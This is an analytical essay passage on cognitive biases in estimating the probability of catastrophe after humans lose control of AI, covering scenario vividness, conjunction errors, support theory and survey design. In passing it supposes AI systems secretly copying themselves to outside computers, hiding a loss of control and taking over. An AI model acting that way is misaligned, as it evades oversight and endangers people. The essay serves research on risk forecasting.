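The figures in the table are a poor guide to how large any effect on P(C|L) would be. All of them are small probabilities, and an estimate of 50% can't triple. The psychologists also designed their questions to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make the error in ordinary forecasting. But people also make it when their estimates are larger. In another version of the heart attack question, students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and then the percentage who were over 55 *and* had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students.

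### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

A story can also change people's expectations when they aren't comparing a longer description with a shorter one. In the first of two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would than those who imagined Ford winning.

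Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causal connections an explanation creates. Carroll proposed a simpler cause, the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. On this view, a scenario could raise an estimate even if its causal claims added nothing.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. The subscriptions make it harder to argue that people were only giving the experimenters the answer they seemed to want.

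Derek Koehler's 1991 review of this research suggests that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily assume it's true and interpret the evidence with that assumption in mind. As a result, they can become more confident in the outcome without learning anything new.

Some people who estimate AI risk have spent years working out how a takeover might go, while the students in the experiments imagined an election result for a few minutes. Repeatedly imagining an outcome can strengthen the effect, so these people's estimates may be especially prone to it. They have also had far more time to find real problems and dangers, and the student experiments can't show whether that knowledge or the repeated imagining influences their estimates more.

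### Why people make conjunction errors

Other researchers have found the conjunction fallacy many times. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) cites five later papers by other authors, and the 2018 review notes that children, experts and people with statistical training all commit it. But *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) points out that many of these experiments report only the share of people who made the error, not the probabilities they gave. Those experiments are good evidence that the error is common, but almost no evidence of how many percentage points a story would add to an expert's estimate.

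The consequences for expert estimates depend on why people make the error. They may be following the ordinary rules of conversation. Someone choosing between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" could reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist. People may also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". If experts interpret questions in these ways too, their beliefs could be consistent, and more careful wording would be enough to fix the problem.

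Tversky and Kahneman considered this possibility. They agreed that "a feminist bank teller" better answers the question of what Linda is up to these days, because it is more informative. But people also made conjunction errors when they gave numerical estimates or chose between bets, where the word "probable" is less likely to explain the error. The conversational reading also fits the Poland experiment poorly, because neither group saw the other group's question, so nothing suggested that a break in relations meant a break without an invasion.

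*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* discusses a related objection from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. The health survey partly supports him. When students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share who made the error fell from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Some people still made the error, so the format can't fully explain it.

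Another possibility is random noise. The same forecaster might say 1% today and 3% tomorrow, so if the right answers to two questions are close together, chance alone will sometimes put the forecaster's estimates in the wrong order. If noise is the cause, averaging the answers of many experts would remove much of the problem.

Noise doesn't easily explain the Poland result, because the result is a difference between two averages and the longer question would need to have produced much noisier answers. Random picks from the nine options would average about 1.6%, so careless answers do push a tiny estimate upward. But if everyone's careful answer was 0.14%, half of the group that read about the invasion would have had to pick at random to raise its average to 0.47%, which seems like a lot for professional analysts.

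People may also confuse the probability of a claim with how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose researchers catch AI systems secretly copying themselves to outside computers. This might raise the probability of one detailed extinction story from 0.1% to 1%, and the probability of extinction from any cause from 10% to 11%. The story is now ten times more likely than it was, but extinction in general is still 11 times more likely than the story. An expert who confused the two would overrate whichever scenario best matched the latest incidents. Averaging several experts' estimates wouldn't help much, because they would all have read about the same incidents.

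People may also confuse joint and conditional probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an outcome would be *given* its cause than how likely the two are to occur together. They checked whether students were answering the conditional question instead. Students asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had heart attacks gave an average of 59%. Those who had made the error in the original question gave 45% for the share of all the men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. So the students hadn't fully swapped one question for the other, but the conditional probability may have pulled their answers upward.

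A question about the joint probability of loss of control and extinction may therefore get an answer that is too close to P(C|L), as with the inability wording. An estimate of P(C|L) could be distorted in the same way. Someone who has just read about an engineered virus might instead estimate the chance of extinction given both loss of control and the virus.

### Outcomes that are hard to picture

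All of this suggests that experts should distrust good stories. But one could also reasonably argue that people underestimate outcomes they can't picture, and that a good story corrects this mistake.

*On AI Doom* makes this argument using Covid-19. In 2019 the US had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock, although a serious respiratory outbreak would have required about 3.5 billion. According to the essay, closing the gap would have cost perhaps $2 billion. National stockpile officials asked for $1 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines. The stockpile's director remembered the anthrax attacks after 9/11, which had killed five people, but no politician alive had lived through a severe, fast-spreading pandemic. The essay argues that readers likewise dismiss human extinction from AI because they find it hard to imagine everyone being dead in ten years.

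A single disaster chosen in hindsight can't show that people generally underestimate unfamiliar events. Budgets also depend on politics, not only on how likely people think a disaster is. The same essay mentions an opposite case, in which the disaster was very easy to picture but experts never considered the danger serious. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, people called the laboratory in tears because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

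The Poland experiment fits this argument better than it first appears to. If the forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break never thought of an invasion, their 0.14% may have been too low. The group that read about both had received a useful hint, and its 0.47% could be closer to the right answer. A break must be at least as likely as a break with an invasion, so the two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong. Neither the invasion nor the break happened in 1983, as either estimate would lead us to expect.

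This defence is weaker for the health survey, because the same people answered both questions and would have known without a hint that older men have heart attacks.

Difficulty in thinking of examples can also lower an estimate. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people who recalled 12 occasions when they had been assertive judged themselves less assertive than people who recalled six. Recalling 12 was hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. Someone who struggles to think of even one convincing route from loss of control to extinction may likewise conclude that extinction is unlikely. But the route might be hard to imagine only because nobody has seen anything like it.

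Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that works, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. After loss of control, an AI system's successful plan to kill everyone can be told as a single clear story. The plan could also fail because of any of hundreds of small accidents, none of which would make much of a story, so readers may underestimate the chance that humanity survives.

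But if someone pictures humanity's plan to regain control, the bias lowers their estimate of catastrophe. They imagine the plan succeeding and give too little weight to the hundreds of small accidents that could make it fail.

### When a story is evidence

A story should raise an estimate when it shows the forecaster a route to catastrophe that she had overlooked. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction given loss of control at 10%, after considering wars and engineered viruses. She then reads a scenario in which AI-run industry overheats the planet. If she had never considered this, and now sees a 4% chance that overheating would kill everyone and nothing else would, her estimate should rise to 14%. If her 10% already included overheating, her estimate should stay the same, however well written the scenario is.

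An outcome is at least as probable as any story that leads to it, so the story's probability is a lower bound. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for setting such bounds, stimulating the imagination, and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using a scenario as the main way to estimate a probability. Carlsmith is similarly wary of his own threat model, which he says feels like "a very specific way things could go".

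A detail is useful if someone could check it and the answer would change the estimate. For example, a scenario in which AI systems order a virus from a commercial laboratory depends on whether laboratories check their customers' identities and orders, which investigators can find out. The estimate should rise a little if those checks are weak and fall if they are strong. The name of the fictional company and the conversations in its offices make the scenario more vivid but give no reason to change the estimate.

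Stories can also provide evidence against an outcome. If skilled writers have tried for years to describe a route to extinction and every version relies on the same implausible step, that is a reason to lower the estimate. But one coherent takeover story is weak evidence for takeover, because a good writer could produce an equally coherent story about humanity regaining control. Scenario writers also choose which story to tell, and they may find it hard to set that story aside when they estimate its probability. This is one reason to have different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities.

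### Experiments with AI stories and arguments

No published experiment seems to have measured readers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe before and after they read AI 2027. A few studies are similar, but each differs from that test in an important way.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest test of how a vivid AI scenario affects experts' views. Field surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading.

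Respondents' views moved slightly towards greater concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured agreement with statements, and someone could raise their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 10% without changing any answer.

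In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 members of the American public estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read a short argument, and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%, from around 24%.

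Including counterarguments mattered more. In the first small round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised theirs. AI Impacts also included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, so their reactions may not show much about an argument's quality. The polls were informal and tested arguments rather than causal stories.

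*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger shift after a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed objections with a moderator and the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift. People chose from ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

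| Earlier exposure to the topic | People | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale after about an hour. That would be reasonable if they were hearing about routes to catastrophe for the first time, but it could also happen if they were easier to impress. The event had no control group, Soares is one of the paper's two authors, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

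Experiments on other subjects suggest that a vivid story can make a danger feel closer without changing opinions by the same amount. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story with an AI system about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. This made the problem feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for a cyberattack on satellites. The effect on policy attitudes was 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. The researchers didn't ask participants how likely the events were.

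Making a threat seem imminent doesn't always alarm people more either. In a survey that UC Merced describes, people who read that AI would threaten jobs by 2026 weren't significantly more alarmed than people who read that it would do so by 2060.

A frightening scenario could even raise expectations of a good response. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an online experiment in which 42 people estimated the chance of cooperation between the US and China, about half of them after imagining being the US president during an AI crisis with China. The results suggest that imagining the crisis raised the estimates, but groups of about 20 are too small to establish this.

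The claim that detailed takeover stories inflate experts' estimates of P(C|L) is therefore an inference from research on other subjects. The small shifts among specialists don't disprove it, because most specialists had probably read many such stories before being surveyed, and their first answers would already include any effect.

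## What happens to outcomes the question leaves out?

A takeover story describes one path from loss of control to catastrophe and leaves out the other ways things could go. A survey question that mentions only catastrophe also leaves out other outcomes. People can neglect these outcomes, which makes their estimate of P(C|L) too high, or neglect other causes of catastrophe, which makes it too low.

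A rival outcome is something other than catastrophe that could follow loss of control, such as humans regaining control. Someone who forgets rival outcomes will overestimate P(C|L).

A rival cause is something other than loss of control that could produce the catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic started by terrorists. These dangers don't go away when humans lose control of AI, so someone who forgets them will underestimate P(C|L) and overstate the share of total risk that comes from loss of control.

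In the first section's illustrative futures, 100 of the 200 losses of control ended in catastrophe, including about 10 that would have done so anyway. An analyst who overlooked rival causes of catastrophe would count only the other 90 and put P(C|L) at 45% instead of 50%. The analyst would also miss the 40 catastrophes in futures where humans kept control, and so would put P(L|C) at 100% instead of 71%. Neglecting rival causes therefore distorts P(L|C) much more than P(C|L), unless the background dangers are large. Neglecting rival outcomes of losing control can distort P(C|L) far more than neglecting rival causes does, because an analyst who couldn't think of any would put it at 100%.

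### Support theory

Amos Tversky, who co-wrote the study with the Poland question, and Derek Koehler proposed the main theory of this kind of neglect in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The formula is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A is the possibility in question, B is the alternative, and exactly one of them is true. The s stands for support, which is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Support can come from data, such as a crime rate, or from how easily examples come to mind.

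The theory also assumes that a broad description gets no more support than a list of its parts. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives homicide as an example. "Homicide" gets at most as much support as "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", which in turn gets at most as much as the total for the two kinds when people judge them separately.

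Suppose a forecaster is thinking about what would follow loss of control. Her support for catastrophe is 3 and her support for "no catastrophe" is 2, so she puts P(C|L) at 3/5, or 60%. The question then replaces "no catastrophe" with four outcomes:

| Outcome (illustrative) | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans regain control | 1.5 |
| Humans and AI systems coexist | 1.2 |
| The takeover fails or is only partial | 1.0 |
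| The loss of control stays local | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.5 |

Her support for catastrophe is still 3, but her estimate falls to 3/7.5, or 40%. She may have forgotten some of the four outcomes, or she may have known about all of them and given them little weight until she saw them written down.

Koehler and his co-authors added that people discount the unlisted alternatives more when the evidence for the listed one is strong. In their first experiment, 115 students and staff at Stanford judged how likely a social science student was to major in each of four subjects, given one course the student had taken. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but only seven people had totals that low. The totals were highest when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit all four subjects fairly well, and lower for French literature and physics.

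News about AI could have a similar effect. Suppose some AI agents escape from a test and engineers shut them down a week later. This makes both catastrophe and recovery after loss of control easier to believe in. If it raised the support for all five outcomes in the example by a fifth, it would favour none of them over the others. But under Koehler and colleagues' model, fitted to the example, the forecaster who saw only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would raise their probability of catastrophe from 60% to 67%.

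### Doctors, and a car that won't start

Experts make this mistake about subjects they know well. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) told 59 hospital doctors about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half got a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

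All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. With the short list, they gave "none of the above" 50%. With the long list, they gave a total of 69% to "none of the above" and the three new diagnoses, which together covered the same possibilities. Their probability for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors had presumably all heard of appendicitis, one of the new diagnoses, so ignorance doesn't explain the change.

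In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old farmer who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome for the patient | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Each group seems to have focused on the outcome it was asked about and discounted the other three. The total goes well above 100% only when there are more than two outcomes. In a group of 149 medical students, half estimated the chance that the farmer would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die there. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

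This makes the neglect difficult to detect in a survey about AI. The organisers could ask half the respondents for the chance of catastrophe after loss of control and the other half for the chance of no catastrophe. The two averages might add up to 100% even if everyone had overlooked most of the ways to avoid catastrophe. However, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs of such answers that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less, which the original version of support theory doesn't allow.

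The wording can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) is the classic study of omitted possibilities. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. The researchers showed different people different versions of a tree covering the reasons a car might fail to start. Participants were quite insensitive to what had been left out. If a tree doesn't mention the battery, people should add the probability of a flat battery to "other problems", but they mostly added too little.

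*Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. This suggests that the number of separate entries in a question matters more than the detail given about each one.

In another experiment, 32 men with experience planning searches were given a fictional missing-person case. Some first considered five ways the person could have left the search area, while others first considered ways the person could still be inside it. The first group then gave a higher probability that the person was outside the area.

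### What could follow loss of control besides catastrophe

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) gives the fullest list of ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Some of these aren't rival outcomes because humans never lose control, for example if scientists never manage to build AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous. The rest of the list and the definitions in the first section suggest four rival outcomes.

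- *Humans regain control.* A frightening accident might persuade governments to shut down the systems responsible and ban more powerful ones.
- *A takeover fails or is only partial.* AI systems might botch every attempt, or several misaligned systems might hold each other in check.
- *The loss stays local.* A company loses control of a system, and someone else disables it before it spreads. This covers most of what the Apollo team calls "deviation", and some of its "bounded" cases.
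- *Humans and AI systems coexist.* The AI systems might run the world's governments and otherwise leave people alone, or take the Earth while humans settle on other planets.

None of the four is reliable. Regaining control through a ban depends on how people react to accidents. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships, and that the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power in the US although it injured nobody. But air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and car accidents kill over a million, and cars keep getting bigger.

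The three philosophers think an accident is more likely to produce a ban if AI clearly caused it and developers couldn't have prevented it with a small fix. Small accidents are likely, but they probably wouldn't persuade anyone to ban AI. A very large accident would be persuasive but might itself be the catastrophe. The ban would also have to last. The philosophers consider a period of a few thousand years, and none of their historical examples has held back a technology for nearly that long.

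The time frame also complicates estimates for failed takeovers. Even if each attempt has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is only about half a percent. A forecaster who assumes a single attempt will therefore give this outcome much more weight than one who assumes many.

Coexistence counts as an alternative to catastrophe only under some definitions of catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* counts humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives, but not if people can no longer make meaningful choices. A future in which AI systems keep humans in a kind of wildlife refuge could therefore count as survival or not, depending on how much choice people have there. If catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, coexistence is an alternative only when humans keep real power over their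 future or regain it later.

### Turning survival stories into a probability

Cappelen and colleagues group the possibilities into four survival stories:

1. *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
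4. *Oversight*: some of them do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. A forecaster estimates the probability that each layer fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four numbers to get the chance of doom. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

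The paper does this for five imaginary forecasters. The first column of figures below shows its results. The other two columns leave out the layers that have already failed, to bring the estimates closer to P(C|L).

| Imaginary forecaster | Doom | Doom, supposing extremely powerful AI | Doom, supposing alignment has failed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (90% for each layer) | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
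| Moderate optimist (50% for each) | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| "Alignment fan" (10%, 20%, 50%, 40%) | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" (5%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 48% | 72% | 90% |
| Pessimist (10% for each) | 66% | 81% | 90% |

The philosophers made up the figures for the layers to show how the method works, so the table doesn't report anybody's forecast. But they do think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the chance of doom is at least 5%. They point out that even someone who is 80% confident that at least one of the two plateaus will happen has to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to get below that.

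Two of the paper's calculations are wrong. A forecaster who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put the chance of doom between 32% and 81%, but the paper gives the lower bound as roughly 24%. The paper also says the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of doom to the optimist's. Their chances of survival, almost 100% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

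None of the columns is exactly P(C|L), because loss of control doesn't happen at one particular layer. AI systems that take over the world and spare everyone belong under "alignment" in this scheme, since a system counts as aligned if it doesn't want to destroy humanity. If loss of control means that people can no longer detect and disable dangerous systems, then all four layers have failed, and every forecaster in the table has to answer 100% because the model has no fifth layer.

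### Is the list complete?

Cappelen and colleagues mention that readers could add a layer for "other survival stories". If that layer had a 20% chance of working once the others had failed, every estimate in the table would fall by a fifth. The moderate optimist's 6.25% would become 5%, and the 100% estimate would become 80%.

Dung (2025), replying to the journal version of the paper in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argued that the omission matters. The method counts every future missing from the list as doom, so its result is an upper bound. A chain of steps towards disaster, like Carlsmith's, gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods together. That seems sensible, but the accuracy of both bounds depends on the probabilities people put in.

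Dung's main example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the misaligned ones. The original paper briefly covered misaligned systems that block each other, but not this. Cappelen and colleagues accepted it as a fifth story and sketched a simple argument that a world with many systems is safer. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is one superintelligence, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many, about half are aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about half of the resources. But the systems might fight instead, it might be easy for misaligned ones to destroy humanity anyway, and making systems aligned might also make them weaker. Cappelen and colleagues don't know which world would be safer overall.

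They accepted in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that the bound is far too high. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The host can list the reasons the friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list.

This comparison isn't very reassuring. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen what follows a large-scale loss of control. The doctors in the abdominal pain experiment were much more like the host, since they had years of experience with what makes people ill. They still either gave too little probability to the diagnoses that the short list left out, or gave those same diagnoses too much when the long list included them.

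A psychological bias may also make the survival method's estimate of doom too low. The method spells out the ways to survive and treats doom as whatever remains. According to support theory, people give more weight to the possibilities that a question spells out, so they may overestimate the probability of each survival story. Leaving out survival stories has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

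### When a longer list misleads

So far, unpacking "no catastrophe" looks like a correction. But a longer list of survivable outcomes can itself bias the answer downward.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that when people divide probability among the entries on a list, they start from equal shares and don't move far enough from them. Their answers therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Suppose a forecaster's considered view is that P(C|L) is 60%, but her answer ends up halfway between that and an equal share.

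| Entries on the list (illustrative) | Catastrophe's equal share | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% | 55% |
| Catastrophe, four rival outcomes | 20% | 40% |
| Three kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 75% | 68% |

Her answer is 40%, as in the support theory example. The longer list may have reminded her of neglected outcomes in that example, but here it only pulled her answer towards 20%. Her answer falls from 60% to 40% in both cases, so we can't tell from the fall whether the longer list helped.

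The medical experiments have this problem as well. The short list of diagnoses had three entries and the long one had six, so an equal share for gastroenteritis was 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one. The doctors gave it 31% and 16%. Those figures are suspiciously close to equal shares, so some doctors may have been dividing probability evenly across the list rather than remembering appendicitis. But the doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, well over its equal share, so they weren't just dividing by three.

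One check would be to split an outcome without suggesting any possibility people might have overlooked. For example, "humans regain control" could become "humans regain control on a weekday" and "humans regain control at a weekend". If P(C|L) fell when the list included both, the cause would be the length of the list.

Listing more outcomes doesn't always lower the estimate for catastrophe. Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells found in 1998 that an outcome seems more likely when its alternatives are many and weak than when one of them is strong, even if their total chance is the same. People seem to compare the outcome with its most likely alternative. A catastrophe with a 40% chance is less likely than a single alternative with 60%, but more likely than any one of four alternatives with 15% each.

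Unpacking can also make the unpacked event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) often found this effect across six studies, especially when people already had the details in mind. The longer description was harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely. A list of outcomes other than catastrophe may therefore help newcomers who have never thought about them, but make survival seem less likely to specialists who have.

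### Catastrophes with other causes

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that people tend to neglect alternative causes when they reason from a cause to its effect, but not when they reason from an effect back to its cause. Estimating P(C|L) requires the first kind of reasoning, and estimating P(L|C) requires the second. If the same pattern holds for AI, someone estimating P(C|L) may forget that a nuclear war could still happen after humans lost control, but remember it when estimating what caused a catastrophe. Omitted causes would then distort estimates of P(L|C) mainly when the question or model, rather than the estimator, leaves them out.

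An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest tried to include the omitted outcomes. It estimated the risk from every kind of AI-related catastrophe, assuming that somebody would develop AGI by 2070. The catastrophes that don't involve loss of control include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics made more likely by AI that people still control, and a small group using AI to hold on to power indefinitely.

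| Supposing AGI by 2070 | Through loss of control | Through other AI routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Catastrophe that humanity can recover from | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The 26% comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its users gave a 38% chance that by 2100 a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if one did. Multiplying these gives 17%, and dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%. The division assumes that AI can't cause such a catastrophe unless AGI arrives by 2070.

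The entry then split the 26% into 16 branches using four questions: how intense the competition to build AI is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether they are aligned. For each branch, it gave a guess for how much of the risk comes from loss of control and how likely humanity is to recover.

If the entry's numbers are right, people who worry only about loss of control are missing half of the existential risk from AI. But nearly all of those numbers are guesses, as the entry admits. The Metaculus question was about failures of AI, and users might have counted a nuclear war that AI made more likely as a nuclear catastrophe. In that case, the 26% leaves out some of the routes the entry was meant to include. A commenter also pointed out that the model, which was built to cover everything, left out AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the reply was that this sounded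 right and hadn't come up.

The entry's 5.7% is the joint probability of loss of control and existential catastrophe, given AGI, though the entry confusingly labels it as the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control. Dividing it by 9.1%, the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control given AGI, gives a 63% chance that such a catastrophe is existential. The same calculation gives 36% for catastrophes from other routes.

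The 63% also differs from P(C|L) because every future in the model already contains a catastrophe, which leaves out losses of control that end without one. If half of all losses of control caused no catastrophe, P(C|L) for existential catastrophe would be about 31%. The entry gives rival causes more attention than almost any other estimate does, but three of the four rival outcomes above hardly appear in it.

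Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took a different approach, in a survey of people who work on AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among several scenarios. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the options:

- a superintelligence that improves very quickly and pursues goals nobody intended
- AI systems that behave well until they have a chance to seize influence
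- AI systems that pursue easily measured targets at the expense of what people really want
- a war between countries that AI helps to bring about
- deliberate misuse of AI
- something else

The five named scenarios got roughly equal probabilities, and "something else" got more than any one of them. With the fault trees, by contrast, people gave too little probability to whatever the researchers had left out. People who work on AI risk apparently think the catastrophe might take a form that nobody has listed.

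The near-equal answers could mean that respondents considered the five scenarios about equally likely, or that they had little idea and spread their answers evenly, as partition dependence would predict. People in government and policy gave slightly higher estimates for war and misuse, and technical people gave slightly higher estimates for AI systems that pursue the wrong targets, so the way the list divided the outcomes doesn't fully explain the averages.

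This survey is about P(L|C), like the question about causes that Kauk put to the language models, but it included an "other" option, which Kauk's question lacked. The first three scenarios involve loss of control. War and misuse don't have to, and "something else" may or may not. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five named scenarios got 15% and "something else" got 25%. Loss of control would then account for between 45% and 70% of the risk, depending on what the respondents meant by "something else".

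## Which ways of asking reduce these biases?

Nobody can check an estimate of P(C|L) against an actual outcome, so the evidence for better ways of asking comes from other subjects, such as baseball seasons, past wars and medical cases. Most of the methods below helped somewhat in those experiments, but a few made answers worse when the organisers applied them too strongly.

### Define both events precisely

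The simplest method is to define L and C so precisely that a later observer with full records could say whether each one happened. Decision analysts call this the clarity test. "Humans lose control of AI" fails the test because a slow handover has no clear date. A version that comes much closer to passing is "before 2051, at least ten governments declare that they have tried for 30 days to shut down AI systems and failed".

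A precise definition stops people from answering different questions, as safety leaders did when they read "disempowerment" in four different ways. No published experiment seems to have measured how much such a definition would narrow the spread of estimates of P(C|L).

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts precise descriptions with the vague prompts on most prediction markets, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris by some date. Its example of a precise description comes from a US government exercise in which insurers have to estimate their losses from an attack. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, in a light wind from the southwest.

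Those details help because the insurers are estimating losses assuming the bomb goes off. The same details would ruin a question about probability, since the chance of a bomb at that corner at that minute is practically zero. A good definition of L therefore sets thresholds and dates but doesn't specify a particular scenario.

The definition with ten governments is precise, but it excludes a gradual loss of control that no government ever declares, and one that AI systems hide. Organisers who care about those cases need a second question, because loosening the definition would make it ambiguous again.

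### Ask for every outcome, then regroup the list

The next method is to list every outcome that could follow loss of control, including the ways humanity could avoid catastrophe, and have people divide 100% among them. This is meant to stop people from neglecting outcomes that the question doesn't mention. But as the doctors' diagnoses showed, a longer list can lower an estimate either by reminding people of other possibilities or by pulling their answers towards equal shares.

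Organisers can separate the two effects by using two lists that mention the same outcomes and have the same number of entries, but group the outcomes differently. One list could have a single entry for catastrophe and four for the alternatives. The other could have three entries for kinds of catastrophe and two for the alternatives. People get much the same reminders from both lists, so any difference in the answers should come mostly from the grouping.

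The forecaster whose answers fall halfway between her considered view of 60% and an equal share would answer 40% on the list where catastrophe's equal share is 20%, and 60% on the list where it is 60%. The organisers can work out her considered view from these answers. The equal shares differ by 40 points and her answers by 20, so she must be moving halfway towards the equal share. Undoing that shift gives her considered view of 60%.

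The calculation is accurate only if both lists influence her equally strongly. It would give the wrong answer if she found one of them confusing or thought of something new between the two. Her two raw answers are still useful as a rough range.

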